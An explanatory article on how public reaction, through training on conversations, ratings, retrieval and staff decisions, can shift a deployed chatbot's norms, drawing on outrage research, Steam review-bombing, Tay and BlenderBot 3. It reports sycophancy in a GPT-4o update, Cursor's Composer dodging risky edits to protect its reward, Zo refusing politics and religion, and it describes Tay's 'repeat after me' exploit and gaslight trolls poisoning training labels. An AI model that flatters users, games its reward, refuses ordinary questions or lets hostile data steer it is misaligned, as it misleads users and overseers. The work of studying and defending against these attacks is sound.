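# Risks of letting public reaction change a deployed AI model's norms in real time

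## How a deployed model's norms are set and changed

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its norms are the standards that govern what it refuses, what it endorses, its tone and its stance on disputed questions. Developers set most of these norms before release, but they also change them afterwards, sometimes within hours. One cause of these changes is public reaction, which covers ratings, complaints, posts, press coverage and campaigns about the model itself or events that come up in users' questions.

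Developers have good reason to listen to public reaction, because users find faults that testing missed and their complaints are often the first sign that a model is doing harm. But if the public can correct a model, a crowd, or a few people posing as one, can also change what it tells millions of others. The standard cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. Most later systems work differently, and how easily a crowd can change their norms depends on where in the system each norm is set.

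### The layers of a model's behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has a neural network predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The resulting base model contains traces of every norm in that text but doesn't consistently follow any of them, so it will continue a rant as fluently as a textbook.

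Further training turns the base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and the low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores are meant to reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training on judgements of whether users like an answer is called preference tuning.

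The weight given to each training signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for popularity. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the definition of accuracy has not changed. OpenAI believes a similar shift was behind its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

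Some developers also publish a model specification, a document stating how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec (2025), and Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Such a document changes nothing until the developer trains on it or tests against it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce artificial training data and to rank answers. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its text usually runs up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. Any employee can propose a change, a group drawn from several departments approves it, and public complaints are a regular source of proposals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. This route is slower than the others for a member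 of the public with a complaint, but it also has the most people checking the result.

The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is a set of text instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can edit immediately, without retraining the model. Anthropic uses one in its Claude apps, but according to its *System prompts*, updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, through which other companies build products on the model. Those companies write their own instructions. Outsiders see only some of these instructions, since for current models Anthropic publishes a single version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

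The last influence is any other material the model is given when it answers. This includes memory, or notes the product keeps about a user from earlier chats, and retrieved material, or web pages and posts fetched when the user asks a question.

These layers can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can issue, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that even a hint from the user can override. Fetched text has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it, so a model should treat a command on a web page as information about the page. Askell and colleagues give nearly the same rule for search results. This is a sensible defence against hidden commands but a weaker one against public mood, because two hundred furious posts about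 a politician may contain no commands, and a model with little other information will still base its answer on them.

Unlike the other layers, memory affects only one user. Someone who tells an assistant to be blunter changes only their own experience, and can change it back. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude users have been able since August 2026 to edit or delete any remembered item in one place across its chat and Cowork products. OpenAI states that personalisation in its consumer products should never override anything ranked above a guideline. An edit to the weights or the app's system prompt reaches people who never asked for it and may not notice, so most of the danger lies in these global changes. However, if a developer trains on personalised chats, one user's taste also has a small influence on the model everyone uses.

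### Four routes from the public to the model

Public reaction reaches these layers in four ways. A developer can train on conversations, so that what users type or do next shapes later versions. It can also train on users' ratings. Retrieval can bring live posts into an answer. Finally, people at the company can read the news and decide to change something.

| Route | Who can act on it | Speed | Whom it reaches | Undoing it |
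|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from conversations | Anyone who uses the product, if the developer trains on that use | Hours at the fastest, otherwise weeks or months | Every user of the next version | Return to older weights; the conversations may stay in the training data |
| Training on ratings | Users who rate answers | Usually weeks or months | Every user of the next version | Return to older weights |
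| Retrieval of live posts | Anyone whose page or post the search tool picks up | Seconds, once the post is in the search results | People who ask about that subject | Wears off as the results change; the developer can also block a source |
| Human decision at the developer | Employees directly, everyone else by putting pressure on them | Hours for a system prompt, longer for weights | Every user of the product | Delete the new text; retraining takes longer to reverse |

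In most products, a model's weights stay fixed during use, so one user's conversation doesn't change the answers the next user gets. But the coding tool Cursor uses data from its users to update its model within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with its Composer model, converts them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. For its earlier Tab model, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and gather data for the next training step. Users don't have to rate responses for this to work. The measures Jackson and colleagues report include how often an edit stays in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

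Those signals are fairly objective evidence of whether code was useful, and it is difficult to think of an equivalent for an answer about immigration. Even with code, the signal had an unintended effect. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it lost no reward for code it had not written. This shifted a norm, the balance between acting and asking, without anyone having chosen to change it. Staff noticed the falling rate of edits in their monitoring and rewrote the reward.

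Explicit ratings usually don't affect a model until its next round of training. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. The pace has since picked up. OpenAI updated a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, twice in March 2026, thirteen days apart. It described the first update as a direct response to user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The second cut back on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

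Retrieval is the fastest of the four mechanisms and the only one through which a post can affect an answer without training or action by an employee. Its effects are also the hardest to reconstruct afterwards, because the same question may retrieve different pages an hour later.

Human decisions vary most in speed, because an employee can change any layer. When OpenAI saw that its April 2025 update had gone wrong, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began rolling the model back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback also discards any improvements in the update. It can happen without a public outcry. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in less than a week because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content.

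Outsiders often can't tell what prompted an edit to a system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two versions of Anthropic's prompt and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence, but the link is an inference. In the same revision, Anthropic told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", which are a common complaint about its style. A single edit may therefore have changed Claude's instructions for every user of the app in response to both a lawsuit and complaints about style. xAI has also rewritten the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, during public controversy.

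### One complaint, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for a two-year-old who has just got into the bottle. The chatbot declines to give a figure and tells him to ring the poison line, but the number it gives went out of service last year. The child is fine. The father posts a screenshot, three million people see it, and the replies converge on demanding that the chatbot stop refusing medical questions.

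Thousands of people then ask the model the same question about doses. Those who are refused argue, while those who get a figure leave satisfied. If the developer trains on these conversations and treats angry follow-ups as failures, the next version will be more likely to give doses to everyone, without anyone at the company having considered whether it should.

Ratings have a similar but slower effect. Cautious medical answers accumulate thumbs-down votes. Some of the people this caution protects are thinking of harming themselves, and they are unlikely to give a refusal a thumbs-up.

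Retrieval can affect the model's answers the same evening. Another parent asks the same chatbot about the same medicine, and the search tool returns the father's thread, where a stranger confidently names an amount that "never hurt mine". The chatbot's answer may now be worse, even though the model's weights and instructions have not changed since that morning.

A journalist calls the developer. At 11 p.m. an employee adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to answer questions about overdoses directly, and by midnight it applies to every conversation in the app.

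The screenshot contains two kinds of complaint. The dead phone number is a factual error, which someone can check against the poison centre's website and correct within minutes. That correction is right regardless of how many people asked for it or why. Whether a chatbot should state dangerous doses to strangers is a question of norms, and looking up a fact won't settle it. The two kinds are sometimes hard to separate. For example, changing what a model calls a disputed territory can look like a factual update but still commit the model to one side.

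The three million views are weak evidence about what the model's norms should be, partly because the people who replied may be unrepresentative. Parents who post differ from the full range of people who ask about overdoses, and people who were content with the old answer had no reason to write.

Some of the reaction may also be deceptive. The father could have doctored the screenshot, or one person could be running several hundred of the accounts that took up his demand. A coordinated campaign, in which many people act together to bring about a particular change, may be an honest protest however large it is. It becomes manipulation when it relies on false identities, false claims or exploited weaknesses instead of reasons or real preferences.

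Sincere people can be mistaken about what happened. Perhaps the chatbot gave the warning signs and the right emergency number further down, and the father, in a panic, cropped them out. Many people would then be outraged over a fault that does not exist.

Public reaction is hardest to handle when people are right about the harm but wrong about how to fix it. A frightened father did get poor help, but that doesn't mean the model should give information about dangerous doses to anyone who asks. Askell and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. They would have the model answer unless the context makes the claim implausible, while acknowledging that answering could harm someone at risk and that refusing could be paternalistic. In the father's case, a better fix might be to keep the rule on doses and put a working emergency number in the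 first line of the answer. A thumbs-down can't convey that suggestion, but a written complaint can if someone at the developer looks beyond the user's demand to the underlying problem.

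## How public reaction becomes a distorted signal

The replies the developer reads under the father's screenshot are a poor record of what users think. Most people who saw the screenshot didn't reply. Those who did could see which earlier replies had the most likes, and some may have come because a group asked them to. The same things happen when people post opinions about films, airlines and politicians. Much of the evidence comes from review sites and Twitter (now X), where researchers can count the votes.

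### Who bothers to comment

Suppose a developer makes its chatbot more formal and 1,000,000 people use the new version. 5% of them dislike the change, and 10% of those people complain. The other 95% are content with it, and 0.1% of them post praise. The developer receives 5,000 complaints and 950 compliments, so 84% of the comments are negative even though 95% of users accept the change.

The result depends mostly on the gap between the two rates of commenting. Here an unhappy user is a hundred times as likely to write as a contented one. If those rates stay fixed and only the amount of real dislike varies, the comments look like this:

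| Users who dislike the change | Complaints | Compliments | Hostile share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 84% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 92% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |

The hostile share of comments is only 15 percentage points higher for a change that half of all users dislike than for one that 5% dislike, even though the first is a failure and the second may be sensible. The number of complaints is more informative because it is ten times higher for the first change, but this holds only while 10% of unhappy users complain. If a viral post raises that share to 20%, complaints double even though no more users are unhappy. The developer can't tell from the comments alone whether more users are unhappy or unhappy users are complaining more, so it would have to ask a random sample of users.

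Real ratings are lopsided too. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) points out that ratings gathered in experiments form a bell curve, whereas ratings people volunteer online form a J-shaped curve. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2024) attributes the rise at the lowest scores to upset users, who are more inclined to leave a review.

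Self-selection can also hide harm. Someone who gets the wrong dosage from a chatbot and never finds out won't complain. The same 5,000 complaints could therefore lead a developer to overestimate how many people dislike a change and underestimate how many it hurts.

### Rewards for outrage

Among the people who do comment, the angry ones tend to get more likes and shares, and they learn to express more outrage as a result. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) includes two studies of the Twitter histories of 7,331 people. About half had posted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the rest about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and used it to find moral outrage among 12.7 million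 tweets. When the likes and shares for someone's outrage doubled on one day, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next. The estimate controls for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other posts got.

The effect is small. Brady and colleagues suggest that it could build up over time, although in their data it was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. The effect was about the same size in the United Airlines group, which is the closer parallel to a backlash against an AI company.

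Tweet histories can't establish cause, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from a simulated network and then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went by. Those whose feed was three-quarters outrage favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes. The instructions told participants to win as many likes as they could, so the experiments show that people learn which posts a network rewards, but not that anyone became angrier. The classifier can't show that either, because it measures only what people write.

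The gap between people's words and feelings can mislead those who read their posts. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with tweets about American politics. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), the researchers asked people within 15 minutes of tweeting how outraged and how happy they had felt. Another 650 people then read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. The readers overestimated the outrage but judged happiness more accurately.

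In a follow-up, participants who saw a feed full of outraged tweets concluded from a few especially furious posts that the platform's users in general were more outraged. They also rated outrage as more appropriate on the platform than people who had seen a calmer feed did. An employee who scrolls through replies to decide whether to edit a system prompt is in much the same position. Employees who follow politics on social media may overestimate outrage more than most, since Brady and colleagues found more overestimation among people who used social media more to learn about politics.

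Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalyzed the data behind the 2023 result and found that a processing error had duplicated observations in three of the five studies. After correcting the error, Carriere still reproduced all the reported effects. The reanalysis rules out a mistake in the calculation, but it doesn't show that the effects would appear in a new sample of people or on a different platform.

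A few people may also write most of what everyone else reads. Brady told Popular Science in *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* that a minority of more extreme users produces much of the political content on social media, and made a similar remark to Northwestern University about the most extreme posts. These are a specialist's observations and come without figures. Still, they are a good reason for a developer to count the people who complain and not just the posts, since one angry user can post forty times.

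### Copying earlier votes

Early votes on a comment affect later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in 2013 on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, giving some an undeserved positive vote and others a negative one. Because chance decided which comments got a vote, differences in later scores could not be due to quality.

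The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would ordinarily have upvoted a comment, about 66 would do so after the fake upvote. The advantage lasted, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a final score depends partly on which votes happened to come first. Some of the effect came from people changing their opinion and some from more people voting.

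False negative votes attracted more negative votes, but they also attracted people who wanted to correct an unfair score, and the corrections outweighed the added negative votes. Crowds may still be vulnerable to false hostility. Duncan Watts, who had studied social influence himself, asked whether this particular site simply had a habit of voting things up. In any case, hostile comments can receive positive votes too. If a campaigner gives the first few likes to a post attacking a chatbot, other users may follow and push it to the top of the thread.

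Muchnik and his colleagues found positive herding in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news. *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomised experiment with video on demand, suggests that some ratings are less prone to herding because people who have enough outside information about a product's quality may rely less on what others think of it. Film viewers can look up reviews, but someone deciding whether a chatbot was too soft on a politician has no comparable measure, and politics is among the subjects where the herding appeared.

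Users of most chatbots can't see one another's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they can't copy them directly. Likes on public posts about the chatbot are visible, so people can copy those reactions. A user who has just read a popular thread about how preachy the model has become may also rate its next answer differently.

### Organised voting

Unlike the distortions described so far, review-bombing is planned. People post a sudden mass of ratings to punish or promote something, often for reasons unrelated to its quality. Most of the well-documented cases involve video games.

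Sony released *The Last of Us Part II* on 19 June 2020. Its trailers had revealed enough for opponents to organise in advance, probably on anonymous forums such as 4chan, according to Cantone and colleagues. Some disliked what the sequel did with the first game's hero. Others objected to its female leads and gay romance, which they considered political propaganda. Within days the game was the most-reviewed item on Metacritic, a site that publishes both critics' and users' scores. Its user score fell below 5 out of 10 and settled at 5.7 after 40 days and about 65,000 reviews, compared with a typical score on the site of about 7.

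Cantone and colleagues analysed the 51,120 reviews in English. About 70% gave a score of 0, 1 or 10, and 79% came from accounts that had never reviewed anything else. These new accounts gave the game slightly higher scores than experienced reviewers did, 5.15 on average against 4.63, which suggests they weren't all fakes run by the bombers. Many belonged to people trying to offset the bombers' low scores, some of whom admitted giving the game a 10 even though they didn't think it deserved one. The score of 5.7 was therefore the average of two opposed campaigns, and few people in either would have chosen it.

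The researchers looked for fake reviews by checking for usernames made only of digits, near-identical names or texts, and words or letters repeated to fill space. They found 1,722 suspicious reviews, less than 4% of the total. The true number may be higher, since well-made fakes lack these signs and Metacritic may have deleted others before the researchers collected the data. Even so, they found no sign that a small group with many false accounts was responsible, and most of the reviewers on both sides seem to have been real people.

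That conclusion dates from 2020. Cantone and colleagues warned that language models could produce fake reviews that even the best detectors miss. Current models can easily write a thousand reviews that share no phrases and discuss specific details of the work under review. Checks for copied text and padding would catch almost none of them. Timing and account history are harder to fake, though a patient operator can run accounts for months before using them to post fake reviews.

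Human campaigners can also disguise their motives. As the weeks passed, more of the lowest-scoring reviews of *The Last of Us Part II* discussed only technical matters such as graphics and acting. Cantone and colleagues suspect that the review bombers noticed their political complaints were backfiring and switched to technical ones. Some of these reviewers may simply have thought the game was poor. A filter that removes political reviews can't separate the two groups, and it gives the campaigners a reason to keep hiding their motives.

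### How well detection works

Coronado-Blázquez looked for review bombing across Metacritic's PC games, flagging any game that users had scored at least 4 points lower than critics. The 68 flagged games averaged 777 reviews each, compared with 80 for the other 5,152. Such gaps hardly existed before about 2010 and became much more common from 2015 or 2016. Coronado-Blázquez then trained a classifier to recognise bombing reviews from their wording. It was 88% accurate, missing 27% of the bombing reviews and wrongly flagging 4% of the others.

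How much the classifier's 4% error rate matters depends on how common review bombing is. If bombers wrote 100 of the 10,000 reviews in a quiet month, the classifier would catch 73 of those and wrongly flag 396 ordinary reviews, so more than five in six of its flags would be false. If they wrote half of 10,000 reviews during a bombing, it would catch 3,650 and wrongly flag 200. The classifier is therefore reasonable for sorting reviews once there is other evidence of a campaign, but bad for discovering campaigns.

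The labels are also unreliable. Nobody knows which reviewers acted in bad faith, so Coronado-Blázquez counted any review with a score of 1 or less as bombing. A broken product gets scores like that too, and on the day of release its graph can look very similar to that of a hate campaign. *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in 2020 with severe technical faults and received very low user scores, which rose to an average of 7.1 over the next three years as its developer fixed the game.

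Better data on who has used a product would help. *Dataset of Negative Reviews from Steam and Metacritic* (Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez García and Bonales Daimiel, 2026) contains 18,250 reviews of six games, and the 13,095 from Steam include how long each reviewer had played. But every review is negative, so the dataset can't show whether people who hardly played were more hostile than the rest.

### What Steam does about review-bombs

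Steam, a PC game store run by Valve, is the largest of these platforms that have tested a formal rule. Since March 2019, Valve has removed what it calls off-topic review-bombs from a game's score. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints the policy in full. Software monitors every game for unusual review activity, without trying to identify the cause, and alerts a team that investigates. If the team decides that the reviews concern something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, Valve leaves every review from that period out of the score. The reviews stay on the site, and users can choose to have them counted.

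When Valve ran the software over Steam's whole history, only a small number of the unusual periods it found were off-topic review bombs. An automatic rule against sudden bursts would have mostly thrown out other reviews, which is a strong argument for having people investigate what caused each burst.

People still have to decide what is off-topic, and Valve contentiously put complaints about copy-protection software and changes to licence terms in that category, on the grounds that the average player doesn't care much about them. Yet Valve's current guidance for developers, Steamworks' *User Reviews*, describes customers' views on a company's business practices as "valid feedback". It also says that when moderators mark a single review as off-topic, the review becomes less visible but still counts towards the score. A single complaint about licence terms therefore counts, but Valve may exclude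 the same complaint if ten thousand people make it in the same week.

When Valve excludes a period of reviews from a game's Steam score, it drops honest reviews along with the rest. The Next Web (2019) criticised Valve for discarding the opinions of players who had nothing to do with a campaign. Valve acknowledges this, but says that it can't read every review and that the distortion is temporary. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020) reports that Valve used the rule 44 times in its first year, but that count doesn't show how many fair complaints were dropped. Valve can't know that number without reading every review in the excluded periods. Rock Paper Shotgun also found only one widely publicised case among the 44, and wondered whether small studios got the same help as large ones.

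Other sites delay user reviews instead. Coronado-Blázquez mentions a 48-hour wait after a game's release, as well as weighted scores. A wait should help against people who rate a game without having played it. It would have helped less with *The Last of Us Part II*, where people who had been preparing since the trailers kept posting very negative reviews for the first four to six days.

### Whether a review-bomb carries information

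Valve tells developers that it has seen no correlation between review-bombs and purchases, and that the surge passes within days. If so, a review-bomb is a poor guide to what customers in general will do, though Valve has an interest in reassuring the studios that sell through its store. In its policy, Valve claims only that these reviews don't predict whether the next buyer will enjoy the game, so they may still be good evidence about something else.

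On 30 October 2026, the studio Behaviour Interactive gave a streamer called TheBurntPeanut all the paid extras for its game *Dead by Daylight*, worth about £301. The streamer had a history of homophobic remarks. When players objected, the game's official account answered "WE CAN TAKE THE HEAT!", as 吳 (2026) reports in *黎明死線DLC爭議引發評論轟炸 揭示Steam社群力量*. Players then posted negative reviews, and by 3 November the game's recent rating on Steam had dropped from "Mostly Positive" to "Mixed".

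Behaviour took back the gift. According to VGC's *Dead by Daylight studio apologises for gifting offensive streamer DLC* (2026), it admitted to "a disregard for the context we were suddenly in". The studio also blamed a community manager who had acted without authorisation. Gach (2026), in *Dead By Daylight Faces Backlash Over Free Skins For BurntPeanut*, found that the apology drew criticism from all sides. Valve nevertheless excluded the reviews of 1 to 6 November as off-topic. Z0RN (2026), in *Dead by Daylight*, reported that the recent rating had returned to "Mostly Positive".

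Both decisions are defensible. The game was as good on 3 November as it had been the week before, so the lower rating would have misled buyers. The players also had a real grievance, which the studio accepted. But Behaviour couldn't tell from the size of the protest how many of its players shared the grievance, and the anger at its apology is a reason not to assume that the loudest demand represents everyone.

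Other campaigns have been just as mixed. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* describes how players posted thousands of negative reviews of two old *Metro* games because the publisher had made the next one exclusive to a rival store. Coronado-Blázquez reports that two-thirds of the reviews of *Overwatch 2* were in Chinese, and 97% of those were negative, because a business dispute had cut Chinese players off from their accounts. Players who can no longer log in probably wouldn't call their complaint "off-topic". Coronado-Blázquez also finds that words such as "promise", "lie" and "refund" are typical of bombing reviews.

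Off-topic complaints are even harder to identify for AI models than for games, because a chatbot's norms are part of the product. Valve can ask whether a complaint bears on a buyer's enjoyment of a game, which a publisher's choice of store usually doesn't affect. If thousands of people organise to object to how a chatbot describes a war, their complaint is political but also directly about its answers. The users who campaigned under the name Keep4o to preserve GPT-4o were also complaining about the product itself. A developer can't dismiss such complaints as off-topic, but it also can't treat their number as a measure of what users in general think.

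It can find out where the surge came from, as Valve advises studios to do. Even a surge that every test in this field would identify as a campaign may have started from a real error, like the dead phone number in the father's screenshot.

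## Chatbots that learn from what users say to them

A review-bomb changes a score, but someone still has to decide how to respond. When a chatbot learns from its conversations, a hostile crowd can bypass that person because whatever the crowd types becomes training material. This supposedly happened to Tay, although there is little evidence that it learned anything from the people who abused it.

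### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to CNNMoney, Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a teenager and entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) adds that engineers first trained Tay on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians.

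Microsoft had some reason to be confident about Tay. Santa Clara University's *a tale of two chatbots* recounts that the company had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. By the time Tay launched, 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and CNNMoney reported no trouble with it.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the campaign against Tay from posts on Twitter and the anonymous forum 4chan. The first 4chan thread about the bot appeared at 11 a.m. on launch day. For nearly six hours people baited Tay more or less at random, which amused them but gave them little control over what it said. At about 4.50 p.m. a Twitter user accidentally found a function that made Tay repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Within five minutes someone had posted instructions on 4chan.

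Tay soon denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 a minute, too many for any team to read before they went out. Microsoft apologised that Friday in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

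According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and some of its new tweets were about drugs. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in the 15 minutes before the account stopped posting.

Microsoft's next English-language bot, Zo, refused to discuss politics or religion and left the chat if a user kept pressing. This protected the company from another Tay, but could leave ordinary questions about an election or a religious holiday unanswered.

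### What the users taught Tay

Microsoft gave two different explanations for Tay's behavior. Its first statement, which Ingram quotes, encouraged the common view that Twitter users taught Tay their views: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A day later, the company blamed a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability it had overlooked. It did not publish the mechanism, so outsiders have had to infer it from the tweets.

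The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied what a user had told it to repeat. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* goes further and argues that Tay didn't learn from its abusers at all, because they dictated its words through what amounted to a back door. A bot with fixed weights and the same repeat function would have posted the same copied tweets, so they aren't evidence of learning.

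Only some of Tay's offensive comments came from users asking it to repeat their words, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets*. In the best-known exception, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had internalised what the trolls taught it. Exploring Possibility Space considers it an ordinary error, in which the program put loosely related words into a stock sentence. The same sentence pattern could have linked Gervais to Jesus and Christianity, and nobody would have blamed trolls for that.

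Other tweets fit either account. TechRadar quotes a reply in which Tay said it had "heard ppl saying" that Donald Trump gets the job done, which looks like recycled user text. But Tay often contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now", so if it learned a view of feminism from users, that view did not last.

The best test of learning is whether text dictated by one user later appeared unprompted in a conversation with another. Exploring Possibility Space first claimed that it had, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. One blogger did the search while Microsoft was deleting tweets from the account, so the result doesn't rule out learning.

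Tay therefore shows that a coordinated group can find a weakness within hours and make a company's bot publish abuse. Whether the group also changed the bot's norms is unknown. The difference matters in practice, because a developer can stop dictation by removing one function or filtering what the bot posts, whereas a model that has learned something bad needs retraining or a rollback. (When xAI's Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the trouble came from its instructions and the posts it was reading, which is different again.)

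Bots can learn abusive language from users. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a hobbyist whose own chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He traced the change through the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and months later it was much better but still lapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but unlike the Tay story, it includes a record connecting the change to the person who caused it.

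### BlenderBot 3 learns in batches

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, saying it aimed to improve the bot through conversations with them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, mention Tay as a warning. They describe the bot in their title as one that "continually" learns, but explain in a footnote that they would train it in large successive batches, not while people were talking to it. A troll could therefore contribute bad data but couldn't change the bot immediately, and the researchers had time to look at the data before training on it.

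In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 26% of conversations were adversarial by this measure. Paid raters judged 45% of the human messages in those conversations to be good, compared with 75% in the rest. They rated the bot's messages good more often in both groups, at 77% and 85% respectively.

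The crudest way to learn from users' messages is to train the model to imitate them. Xu and colleagues tried this on a small version of BlenderBot, and its score from an automatic judge of reply quality fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the effect described in the popular version of the Tay story. The drop was modest, and it reflects poor conversation of every kind, including abuse.

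The researchers got much better results by training a reward model, a program that scores replies, and using it to sort the bot's own past replies into good and bad. They then made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Paid raters judged 94.4% of the replies from the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, up from 85.3% for the original. The adversarial conversations were useful too, and deleting them would have removed some of the best material on safety, because they contained examples of the bot misbehaving under pressure.

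### Telling helpers from trolls

Some users also mislabel messages on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages when half the users labelling them are trolls. They simulated the users, assigning each about ten messages that paid workers had already labelled as safe or unsafe. An ordinary troll reversed 80% of its labels.

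Their filter divides the training data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the others and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. The simplest version removes every example where the user's label differs from the prediction. The more successful version also uses each user's whole record. It removes all examples from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often, and only the mismatched examples from everyone else.

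A softer version gives each message a score that combines its own trustworthiness with the average trustworthiness of the same user's other messages. In a hypothetical example, a doubtful message scores 0.6 and the two parts count equally. If the user's other messages average 0.9, the combined score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the message in the first case and drops it in the second.

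The table gives the classifier's error rate after training on data from different crowds. The last column gives the rate after the researchers removed the trolling perfectly, which they could do only because they had created it.

| Who supplied the labels | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
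| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half careless users | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Half "gaslight" trolls | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at users' records clearly helps against ordinary trolls, but the results for gaslight trolls, in the last row, are worrying. These trolls submit only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and label them all safe. Against them, both filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. They consider this kind of trolling realistic.

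The filters also discard honest contributions. Against ordinary trolls, only 54% of what the better filter removed was trolling. This error rate is tolerable when the labels concern obvious abuse but more serious when they concern disputed norms, because the filter treats disagreement with the predicted label as a sign of bad faith. A minority with an unusual but sincere view of what counts as offensive would look much like a group of trolls. The filter would also have trouble with a campaign of a thousand accounts that send one message each, since none of them has a record to check.

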